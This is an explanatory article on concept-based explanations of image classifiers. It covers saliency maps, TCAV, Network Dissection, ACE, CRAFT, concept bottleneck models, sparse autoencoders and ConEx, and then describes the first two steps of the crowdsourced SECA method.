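# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers and crowdsourced concept extraction

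## What is a concept-based explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. A concept-based explanation describes what the classifier relies on, using everyday words for the contents of pictures, such as objects, parts, colours and textures. These classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so their developers have to find out afterwards which features of an image the network uses. This may matter in practice, because a network can reach high accuracy by relying on an accidental pattern in its training images.

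*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) introduces SECA, a method in which online workers name what they see in the image regions that mattered to a classifier. One example is a classifier that separates ambulances from moving vans. An auditor might ask whether it relies on the cross sign and the flashing light, as it should, or on the blue sky that happens to be behind many ambulances. Balayn and colleagues call this validation, because the auditor has a hypothesis to test. A developer without a hypothesis asks which concepts the classifier relies on, and they call that exploration.

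### From pixels to a class, and back to pixels

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, normally three for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If a photograph's scores are 4.1 for "ambulance" and 1.3 for "moving van", the classifier outputs "ambulance".

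The activations contain everything the network has extracted from the photograph, but a person learns nothing from reading them because they are unlabeled and there are too many. A layer with a 14 by 14 grid of positions and 512 numbers at each position produces about 100,000 activations for a single photograph.

The most common way around this is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that a method rates as most important for one prediction. The basic method calculates how much the ambulance score would change if a given pixel changed very slightly (the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel), and colours each pixel accordingly. A refinement called SmoothGrad averages this calculation over copies of the image with random noise added, which makes the map less speckled. For the ambulance, the map might highlight the roof and side of the vehicle.

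Suppose the bright patch on the side covers an orange stripe. The classifier may have responded to the colour orange, to a long horizontal band, or to the lettering on the band. The heatmap is the same in all three cases, but the classifier would behave differently on an orange removal van in each. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) makes the same point about a red sports car, where the bright pixels don't show whether "car", "red" or "sporty" was decisive. Even if a heatmap marks the right pixels, which is open to doubt, it shows only which part of the image mattered. The concept-based explanation "flashing light and stripe" suggests what mattered in that part.

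In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can fill in the missing part by themselves. The paper also introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activation space that represent concepts. The researchers wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to classify the images by the picture, the caption or both. They trained four networks on versions of this set that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. Then they ran each network on photographs without captions. The drop in accuracy showed how much the network had relied on captions rather than pictures, which gave them an approximate right answer to compare with people's judgements.

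Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, then read saliency maps from two of the networks. Each worker saw maps for only one network and did six tasks, covering the three classes with two kinds of map, including SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four images with their maps, rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were. Workers correctly identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With about 300 judgements, that difference could easily be chance. Workers were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For one of the networks, the picture of the cab had mattered more than the caption, but the workers concluded from the maps that the caption had mattered more.

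This result covers only two kinds of map from that time, tested on a rather artificial task. Kim and colleagues' concept scores agreed with the right answer, but the workers never saw those scores, so the experiment does not show that people read concepts any better than maps.

Later evidence on maps is more mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people with and without them. Maps helped in 55.3% of these 47 studies, did harm in 29.8% and made no difference in 70.2%; the figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output, than when people had to judge the image itself. The choice of mapping method had surprisingly little influence, which makes it doubtful that better maps alone would solve the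 problem. Müller also notes the limit seen in the ambulance example, that a map shows which part of the image counted but not how the classifier used what was there. Even so, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) counts them among the dominant forms of visual explanation.

### What counts as a concept

Balayn and colleagues borrow their account of concepts from cognitive psychology. In this account, people associate a concept with observable properties, some more strongly than others. The strength of the association is called typicality, and psychologists usually measure it by asking people to rate, for example, how typical a cross sign is of an ambulance. A property can be a single concept, such as a cross, or consist of several. Concepts also combine by rules of grammar, noun with noun or adjective with noun, so anyone who knows "orange" and "stripe" understands "orange stripe" without having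 learned it separately.

SECA adopts this scheme almost directly. Its nouns are entity types and its adjectives are attributes, and a user can join them with AND, OR and NOT, as in "orange stripe AND light AND NOT chassis". However, typicality in the psychological work comes from people's ratings, while in SECA it comes from statistics over images and expresses how strongly a concept is associated with the class that the *classifier* predicts. Differences between the two can be useful to a developer. Most people would rate blue sky as a poor sign of an ambulance, so if sky is strongly associated with the prediction "ambulance", the developer has reason to suspect the training photographs.

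Named concepts also make it easier to generalize from single images. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns how the classifier treats a whole class. Saliency maps are local, so someone who wanted a general statement about Balayn and colleagues' 3,000 vehicle photographs, half of them ambulances, would have to go through the maps one at a time, decide what each bright patch covers and keep a tally. With a list of concepts for every image, a computer can do the counting, because "stripe" is the same entry wherever it appears.

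Concepts can also be used in local explanations, for example that the classifier labeled one photograph "ambulance" because of the light and the stripe. Local and global explanations can differ. Stripes may matter for ambulances in general, even if the classifier relied on the cross in a particular photograph.

### Concepts beside the network and concepts inside it

Let $x$ be an image and $y = f(x)$ the classifier's prediction. The concept vector $c(x) = (c_1(x), \dots, c_k(x))$ lists how far each of $k$ concepts is present in the image, as a number from 0 to 1. This follows *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026), which defines a concept as a function that assigns every input a number in that range. SECA uses only 0 (absent) and 1 (present). If the concepts are flashing light, stripe, cross and blue sky, then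 an image of an ambulance with a flashing light and a stripe but no cross, under a grey sky, has $c(x) = (1, 1, 0, 0)$.

A post-hoc method explains a trained classifier without retraining it. It obtains $c(x)$ from the classifier's activations or, as in SECA, from what people see in the salient regions, and then describes how $c(x)$ relates to $y$. The concept layer, the set of named concepts used in the explanation, is separate from the network and does not affect its predictions.

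In a built-in explanation the concept layer is a part of the network. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which first computes $c(x)$ and then predicts from those numbers alone:

$$y = g(c(x))$$

The final step $g$ is often a weighted sum. For example, the ambulance score might be 2 × light + 1.5 × stripe + 1 × cross + 0 × sky. The photograph above then scores 3.5, and the explanation is that the light contributed 2 and the stripe contributed 1.5.

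Changing the entry for "flashing light" from 1 to 0 in the bottleneck model lowers the score to 1.5, which may be enough to change the prediction from ambulance to van. The same edit to a post-hoc concept vector changes the description but not the prediction, because the classifier doesn't use that vector to compute $y$.

The built-in route traditionally requires developers to supply a complete list of concepts before training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that accuracy often suffers when the list is not expressive enough. Balayn and colleagues add that converting a classifier that already works can take considerable resources. They chose the post-hoc route for SECA because it applies to any existing model, but it requires them to show that $c(x)$ has something to do with how the classifier arrived at $y$.

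### Two translations

The concept layer can be thought of as two translations, one from the classifier to concepts and one from concepts to a person. Kim and colleagues describe the first mathematically, treating an interpretation as a function from the space of the network's pixel values and activations to the space of human concepts. They acknowledge that this function need not be perfect and cannot cover every human concept. Marconato and colleagues focus on the person receiving the explanation, and argue that communication works only if concepts with the same name have the same meaning for the classifier and the person.

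A concept-based explanation can be unfaithful to the classifier. *FACE* (2025) calls an explanation faithful if the concepts it highlights are the ones the model actually uses. If the ambulance classifier responds to lettering, but the people who look at the bright patch write down "stripe" because the letters are printed on one, the resulting explanation is wrong but sounds plausible. Its plausibility is a poor reason to believe it because, as *FACE* also warns, human intuitions are often bad proxies for what a model does.

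A bottleneck model is safer in this respect because its prediction depends on the input only through $c(x)$. It is still not entirely safe, because a concept's value can contain more information than its name suggests, a problem Marconato and colleagues discuss as concept leakage. In one of their examples, a network learns to report the shape and size of a small white figure, but its outputs can also contain enough information to guess the figure's *position* better than chance.

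A person can misunderstand a concept-based explanation even when it is faithful to the classifier. The label "light" could mean the flashing lamp on the roof, a headlamp, or a pale colour. Whether a label is useful also depends on the reader's expertise. Marconato and colleagues mention "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need in an explanation but a patient cannot use. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which is mainly about language models, argues that machine concepts differ from human ones at many levels, so a familiar word wrongly suggests that the two match. For example, the concept a developer labels "stripe" may, for the network, cover any high-contrast horizontal band, including a roof rack. The paper proposes coining new words for machine concepts, on the grounds that long descriptions in ordinary words are cumbersome and hard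 to combine with other words. For a classifier that tells ambulances from vans, a longer description is probably good enough.

Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats it as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human defines. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining models, treats it as an interpretable computational feature that the model uses. Human-defined concepts should be easy to understand, but someone must show that the network uses anything like them, while the main difficulty in starting from the network's own features is finding words that fit them.

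*Interpreto* also offers a criterion that covers both translations, which is that people understand a model if they can predict the concept values from the input and the output from the concept values. For the ambulance classifier, a person would have to predict whether "stripe" applies to a new photograph, in the explanation's sense of the word, and then which class the classifier will choose. Someone who misreads the label will get the first prediction wrong. But a person could get both right using a concept that only accompanies the one the classifier uses, such as a cross that is always painted next to the stripe.

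## How can a concept be tied to the inside of a network?

If every ambulance with a stripe also has a cross next to it, researchers cannot tell from photographs of ambulances whether the classifier uses the stripe or the cross. They might be able to tell from its activations, because they can record these for any image, including pictures of striped awnings and church crosses. Several methods connect a concept to these activations, and they differ mostly in how much work a person has to do before and after the method runs.

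### Labels for single units

The simplest possibility is that one part of the network responds to one concept. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for image classifiers, each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one activation at every position of a grid laid over the image. A layer with 512 units therefore produces 512 numbers at each position. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels units automatically by comparing where a unit is active with where an image contains a known concept.

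This requires a large set of images that already carry labels. Bau and colleagues assembled one, called Broden, from five existing datasets, with labels that mostly go down to the single pixel. They tested every unit against 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marks the regions above that level in every image. The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the overlap between the marked and the labelled regions:

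$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where the unit is strongly active, $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a region. If the active regions cover 200 pixels, the labelled stripes cover 300, and 100 pixels belong to both, the score is 100/400 = 0.25.

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and it is labeled with the concept that scores highest. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

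They also asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether the labels described the image regions that activated each unit most. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for simple colours and textures. The method can only assign labels that are in its dataset, so a unit that responds to flashing lights will remain unlabelled, or get a misleading label, if nobody has outlined flashing lights.

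To test whether concepts should be matched to single units, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them (a rotation of the activation space). The mixtures contain the same information as the units, and the network would make the same predictions if the following layer undid the rotation. Yet the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units had. Units are therefore more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures, but a layer can also contain a concept without having a unit for it.

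According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only a small fraction of units pass the 4% threshold even in ResNet, the network that did best, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The same critique points out that a match does not establish what the unit does. To find that out, someone would have to remove the unit and see how the predictions change.

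### A direction fitted to examples

A concept that is spread over many units may still correspond to a direction in activation space. Kim and colleagues use a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to find this direction from examples. To test "stripe", an analyst collects pictures of striped things (about 30 in some of their experiments) and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations in a chosen layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the side with the striped pictures.

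The next step is to ask whether the score for a class rises in that direction. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how strongly the class score reacts to a small change in each activation. Suppose a layer has just two activations, the gradient for one ambulance photograph is (0.6, −0.2), and $v$ is (0.8, 0.6). Then $S$ = 0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.6 = 0.36. This is positive, so making the activations slightly more stripe-like would raise the ambulance score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is true:

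$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$. If 84 out of 100 ambulance photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.84. This does not mean that stripes account for 84% of the prediction. The score uses only the sign of $S$, so a photograph with a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one with 0.36.

Even a random set of example images yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random images. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, the accepted concepts included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

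A vector that passes this test may still not represent the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed people in suits. A vector for "flashing light" could likewise represent emergency vehicles in general if all its examples show them. Later work has mostly changed how the vector is computed. *FastCAV* (2025), for example, describes a faster method that produces similar explanations.

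TCAV tests one concept at a time, so it cannot show whether an important concept is missing from the list. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a completeness score for this purpose. It divides the accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone by the accuracy of the full classifier, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both. For two equally common classes, if the classifier is 95% accurate and the concept scores allow 77% accuracy, completeness is (77 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.6.

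One missing concept can reduce the score to zero. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model whose output depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, where each feature is present half of the time. Someone who knows all the features except one can do no better than guess the output. A low score is therefore a reason to look for more concepts, but it doesn't show where to look.

### Groups found in the activations

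*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which finds concepts automatically so that the user doesn't have to think of them in advance. The user supplies a trained classifier and images of one class. ACE cuts each image into segments of similar pixels at three levels of detail, so a segment may contain a whole vehicle door or just part of the lettering. It enlarges each segment to the size of a normal image, fills the area around it with a uniform value, and runs it through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards outliers, and computes a TCAV score for each group. ACE later served as a point of comparison for SECA.

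*ConceptExplainer* (2022) is an interactive tool built on this method. By default, it takes 50 images of a class, cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments (7,250 in all), and sorts the segments into 10 groups. The user receives these groups with a score for the importance of each, but has to interpret them. If a group consists of orange bands, the user decides whether to call it "stripe", "orange" or "side of the vehicle".

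The segments also cause errors. The original paper acknowledges that its fast segmentation method sometimes produces pieces that are meaningless or contain several things. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adds that the filled-in background can influence the activations, and that each segment can belong to only one group, even if it shows both an orange stripe and a cross.

Their own method, CRAFT, uses rectangular crops instead, because modern classifiers have already seen many crops during training. It takes them from images that the classifier *assigned* to a class, whether rightly or wrongly, since the purpose is to explain the classifier and not the labels. The activations of all crops form a table $A$, with one row per crop, which CRAFT splits into two smaller tables:

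$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. A crop can contain several concepts. For example, a crop with the activations (3, 1, 2) could consist of two parts of the concept (1, 0, 1) and one part of the concept (1, 1, 0). Since none of these numbers can be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognize.

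CRAFT does not rank the concepts by TCAV scores, because gradients in large networks are noisy, and more so the further a layer is from the output. It multiplies the amounts of all concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how the class score $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, a measure from the statistical field of sensitivity analysis:

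$$\mathcal{S}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the class score's variance that remains, on average, when these are fixed and only concept $i$ changes. If the class score were $3M_1 + M_2$, the first concept would have an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the weight. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations in order of importance, the class score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by this index than when they ranked them by TCAV.

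If a concept looks incoherent, CRAFT can split it by repeating the procedure in an earlier layer, using only the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest. CRAFT can also show where in an image a concept occurs. Fel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". They interpreted the two most influential concepts as dirt and as ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

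In tests of CRAFT, people had to predict a classifier's decisions on new images. In a task with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 94.5% of the time on average over three sessions, compared with 61.6% without explanations, 71.0% with ACE and 82.5% with the best saliency method. Without the maps that show where each concept is, CRAFT still reached 84.8%, so it does not need them to outperform ACE. But in a task with two similar species of fox, CRAFT's participants did worse than those without explanations (52.2% against 59.9%), and no other method helped much either.

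### Concepts as a required step

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search through activations by computing the concepts first and then the class from them alone. Training corrects both wrong concepts and wrong classes, so in the standard version someone has to label every training image with the concepts it contains. Labelling Balayn and colleagues' 3,000 vehicle photographs for four concepts would take 12,000 yes-or-no answers. CUB, a collection of bird photographs that researchers often use for this kind of work, has labels for 312 attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern.

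In return, the developer can trace every prediction to named concepts, apart from any extra information that leaks through the concept values. However, the bottleneck model is a new classifier, so it may not rely on the same things as the one a hospital or car maker already uses, even if both were trained on the same images. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, although they mention later versions that convert an existing network or work without a fixed list of concepts. They also note that the concept layer has no spatial detail, so a developer can switch off "stripe" for the whole picture but not just on the roof of the van.

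### Thousands of directions at once

Stevens and colleagues prefer sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used widely on language models and have since applied to many vision models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activations of the network under study, which itself remains unchanged. It translates the activations $a$ into a much longer list $z$ and then tries to rebuild them from that list:

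$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what the autoencoder learns. Training minimizes

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(z)$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes large values in $z$, so most entries end up at zero for any given image. Each entry, usually called a feature, belongs to one direction in activation space. As in CRAFT, the activations are a sum of directions with non-negative weights, but here there are more directions than activations. This many are used because of the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

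A user supplies only unlabelled images and gets back thousands of features, each with the images or image patches that activate it most. Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with text. One feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and found a feature that also responded to their Brazilian pictures. But in a large general collection, the images that activated this feature most showed lamps, so they would have named it wrongly if they had tested only Brazilian pictures.

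Researchers can also test directly whether the network uses a feature. They change one entry of $z$, rebuild the activations, add back the part the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and run the rest of the network on the result. When Stevens and colleagues changed features for bird markings, the predicted species changed as expected. In a network that labels every region of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave the rest of the scene intact.

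*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends the technique to image generators and to models that combine images and text. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies it to an ordinary classifier for aircraft types. Several features corresponded to recognizable aircraft parts, but some responded to more than one thing, and their locations in the image were imprecise.

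*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such features match the concepts people use by comparing them with the attribute labels in CUB. A concept often needed several features. "Striped belly" may split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. Linear classifiers trained directly on the labels, much like those in TCAV, recovered the attributes considerably better than the features did. This suggests that when people already know which concept they want, giving the method examples of it works better than relying on the method to find it unaided.

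Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to produce pairs of bird pictures that differ in a single attribute, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute switched on or off. In one common type of autoencoder, having more features improved the match with the labels but made the response to these edits much weaker. Some of the matches were therefore probably coincidences, which are likely in a search through thousands of candidates. The researchers recommend a moderate number of features.

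Researchers have no agreed measure of success. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) calculated seven quality measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, but that is weak evidence of whether a person can understand the features.

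### ConEx: examples without a collector

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, go back to concept activation vectors and automate the collection of examples. The language model GPT-4o lists visible attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches images of the class for each attribute. ConEx keeps a concept if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of these images and it covers enough of the object. For ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, this left 3,602 concepts.

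ConEx computes a concept's vector by averaging the activations of 100 outlined segments that show the concept and subtracting the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. This is simpler than TCAV's linear classifier and, according to Elisha and colleagues, less sensitive to individual examples. Using segments instead of whole photographs keeps the background out of the vector. In convolutional networks, ConEx also passes the segment's outline through every layer, which avoids most of the filled-in surroundings that caused problems in ACE.

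To explain a single prediction, ConEx makes a map for each concept. The map is bright where the concept is present and a saliency method rates the location as relevant to the class. ConEx then blanks out the concept's region and uses the relative drop in the predicted probability as the concept's weight. If blanking out the floppy ears lowers the probability of "golden retriever" from 0.9 to 0.6, the ears get a weight of one third. The final map is the weighted sum of all the concept maps.

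Elisha and colleagues compared these maps with eight saliency methods by gradually revealing or deleting the highlighted pixels and tracking the prediction. ConEx did best on all the datasets and networks they tried, though by small margins. On one ImageNet classifier, it scored 59.1 against 58.0 for revealing pixels and 8.5 against 9.5 for deleting them, where lower is better. In a survey, 58 participants had to match a highlighted concept with one of five candidates. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE. For vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a set of patches, ConEx can rank the concepts for a class but cannot yet produce maps for single images.

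ConEx can miss background patterns because it requires a concept to cover part of the object. Blue sky does not overlap with the ambulance in front of it, so ConEx would probably discard "blue sky" even if GPT-4o had listed it. GPT-4o is also unlikely to list it, since it is supposed to name what distinguishes ambulances from other things. Elisha and colleagues see the focus on meaningful concepts as a protection against accidental patterns, but it is a drawback for an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on such a pattern.

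### Words before or words after

Every method that starts from words misses concepts that no person or model thought of in advance. Before Network Dissection, TCAV or a bottleneck model can use the concept "flashing light", a person or model must think of it and find or label images of it. ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders can find unexpected patterns, but they show each pattern as a set of pictures that someone still has to name.

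A feature can be hard to name from the images that activate it most. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two features that are most active on nearly the same images, and in the same places, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The researchers could tell the two apart only after strengthening and weakening each feature and turning the changed activations back into pictures.

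They also gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. For features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on one set of bird photographs, the model was right 62.8% of the time with a written description, 66.3% with the most activating images, and 73.0% when it also saw images that activated the feature only weakly. The same language model had written the descriptions from the most activating images, so the descriptions left out some of the information it could use in those images.

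## How does the crowdsourced method SECA work?

In SECA, people describe the salient regions in their own words after the classifier has made its predictions. They don't have to collect examples of a concept beforehand, as with TCAV, or name groups of loosely similar patches, as with ACE.

SECA began as SEFA, a method Soilis introduced in his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (2020). Balayn and colleagues, including Soilis, published a revised version as SECA the next year. Soilis wanted to answer questions about combinations of concepts. For example, a classifier that labels pedestrians as male or female might respond to a white bag together with long hair, or to a white bag *without* long hair. Testing this with TCAV requires pictures that show exactly that combination, and Soilis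 found that collecting pictures for even a single concept can take up to an hour. He instead turned the images into a table of named concepts and analyzed it with ordinary statistics.

The published version has five steps. The thesis has four, because matching different words for the same thing is part of the step that builds the table. The researchers developed the method on three tasks: the pedestrians, which come from street surveillance footage; three sea and freshwater animals (lobster, great white shark and tench); and the ambulances and moving vans.

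### Step 1: saliency maps for a sample of images

SECA takes a random sample of images, runs the classifier on them and makes a saliency map for each prediction. People then label only the highlighted regions. This is cheaper than labelling whole images and excludes objects that had nothing to do with the prediction, but if the map misses a region, no later step can use it.

Balayn and colleagues use SmoothGrad for the maps, although any method that explains single predictions would fit. SmoothGrad builds on the basic gradient map, which is the derivative of the score $S_c$ for class $c$ with respect to each pixel of the image $x$:

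$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

These maps are usually speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this is because the derivative fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. They added noise too faint for a person to see, and a pixel's derivative changed considerably even though the classifier's decision stayed the same. Their remedy is to average the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

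$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a new set of random numbers, one for every pixel value, and $\sigma$ sets how strong the noise is. Suppose a pixel in the sky has a derivative of 0.9 in the original photograph but 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 in four noisy copies. The average over the four copies is 0.1, so the pixel fades from the map. A pixel on the flashing light whose derivative is around 0.5 in every copy stays bright.

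A cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information. They had no correct map to compare with and judged the maps by eye. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that the average describes the neighbourhood of an image slightly better than it describes the image itself. The noise can also push pixel values outside the range of real images. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), this leaves extra noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

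Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. Soilis tried six noise levels and six sample sizes on six images per task, and settled on 5% noise and ten copies. He noted that the settings can introduce artifacts into the maps, and that nobody can say which settings give the most faithful maps.

One of his two reasons for choosing a gradient method was its record in published tests of whether saliency maps depend on the classifier at all. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two such tests. In the first, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones and check whether the maps change. In the second, they shuffle the training labels, retrain the network and compare the maps. Some popular methods produce nearly the same map after either change, so their maps can't reveal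 much about what the network learned.

Soilis's other reason was his own comparison of SmoothGrad with two alternatives. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a relevance score back from the output through the layers to the pixels. LIME approximates the classifier around one image with a simple model and marks the segments with the most weight in that model. Soilis made three versions of the pedestrian set, altering the photographs of women by adding a coloured square in a corner, adding a line along the top, or removing the colour. He then trained a classifier on each version. All three classifiers were more than 99.8% accurate, so they had almost certainly learned the alteration, and a good map should highlight it.

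All three methods highlighted the square and the line to some extent, and pointed to black, white and grey pixels in the third version. The thesis's main text says gradient methods captured the alterations more reliably, but the detailed comparison mostly shows that SmoothGrad's maps are easier to label. LRP's maps were noisy and mixed pixels supporting the prediction with pixels opposing it. LIME marked whole segments without grading the pixels inside them, and its output changed a lot with its settings. Soilis doesn't claim that SmoothGrad is the best choice for other images and models.

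Later evidence supports the choice but is not conclusive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects published results of the two randomization tests. SmoothGrad passed both, and a common variant of LRP passed the one with random weights, but LIME is not listed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the random-weights test only as a complementary check because the test has known shortcomings. The tests can detect that a method ignores the network, but a method that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels.

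SmoothGrad's maps are simpler, but they show only how sensitive the prediction is to a region, not whether the region counted for or against the class. A bright patch on a van's roof rack could have led the classifier to predict "van" or nearly led it to predict "ambulance". The person who labels the patch cannot tell which, so the direction of the effect has to come from the statistics.

### Step 2: the worker's task

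The worker sees each photograph twice, once plain and once with the heatmap over it at 50% opacity, because the heatmap can hide an object's real colour. The worker draws a box around each highlighted region and fills in two fields, one for the entity type and one for its attributes. For a bright patch on a pedestrian's head, the worker might enter "hair" and "black, short", and for a mark on the side of a vehicle, "cross" and "blue". Boxes are less exact than outlines, but workers can draw them faster, and the later steps of SECA don't need exact edges.

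Soilis wrote the instructions for people with no background in computing, and left out terms such as "classification" and "saliency map". Workers don't learn which class the classifier predicted or what its task is. If they knew that it was judging gender, they might look only for hair and faces and overlook a bag or a pavement. They see two finished examples, which Soilis thought might bias them a little, but he considered the task too difficult to explain without any. The images come in random order so that nobody starts with a run of hard ones and loses interest.

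The most consequential decision was to let workers use their own words. A menu of concepts would have produced tidier data, but it would have needed rewriting for every task and included only what its writer expected. Unexpected answers are valuable to an auditor who suspects an accidental pattern. However, three workers may describe the same thing in three ways, so the next step has to reconcile their descriptions.

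The form requires workers to draw at least one box per image and give each box an entity type and at least one attribute. The entity type must be a single word, which discourages people from writing whole sentences. SECA also discards labels from workers who spend less than a set time on each image. These automatic checks catch empty or hasty answers but not wrong ones. Soilis considered adding hidden questions with known answers, a common safeguard in crowdsourcing, but nobody knows the correct description of a salient region. He suggested showing the same image twice and comparing a worker's two answers.

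Soilis tested the task on ten people, half with a background in computer science, by having them label 20 pedestrian photographs. They found the instructions clear and the tool easy to use, but had trouble finding the right words, especially for attributes, although this became easier with practice. He then added more difficult examples to the instructions. In most tests of SECA, the researchers did the labelling themselves, and they separately compared their labels with those of paid workers.

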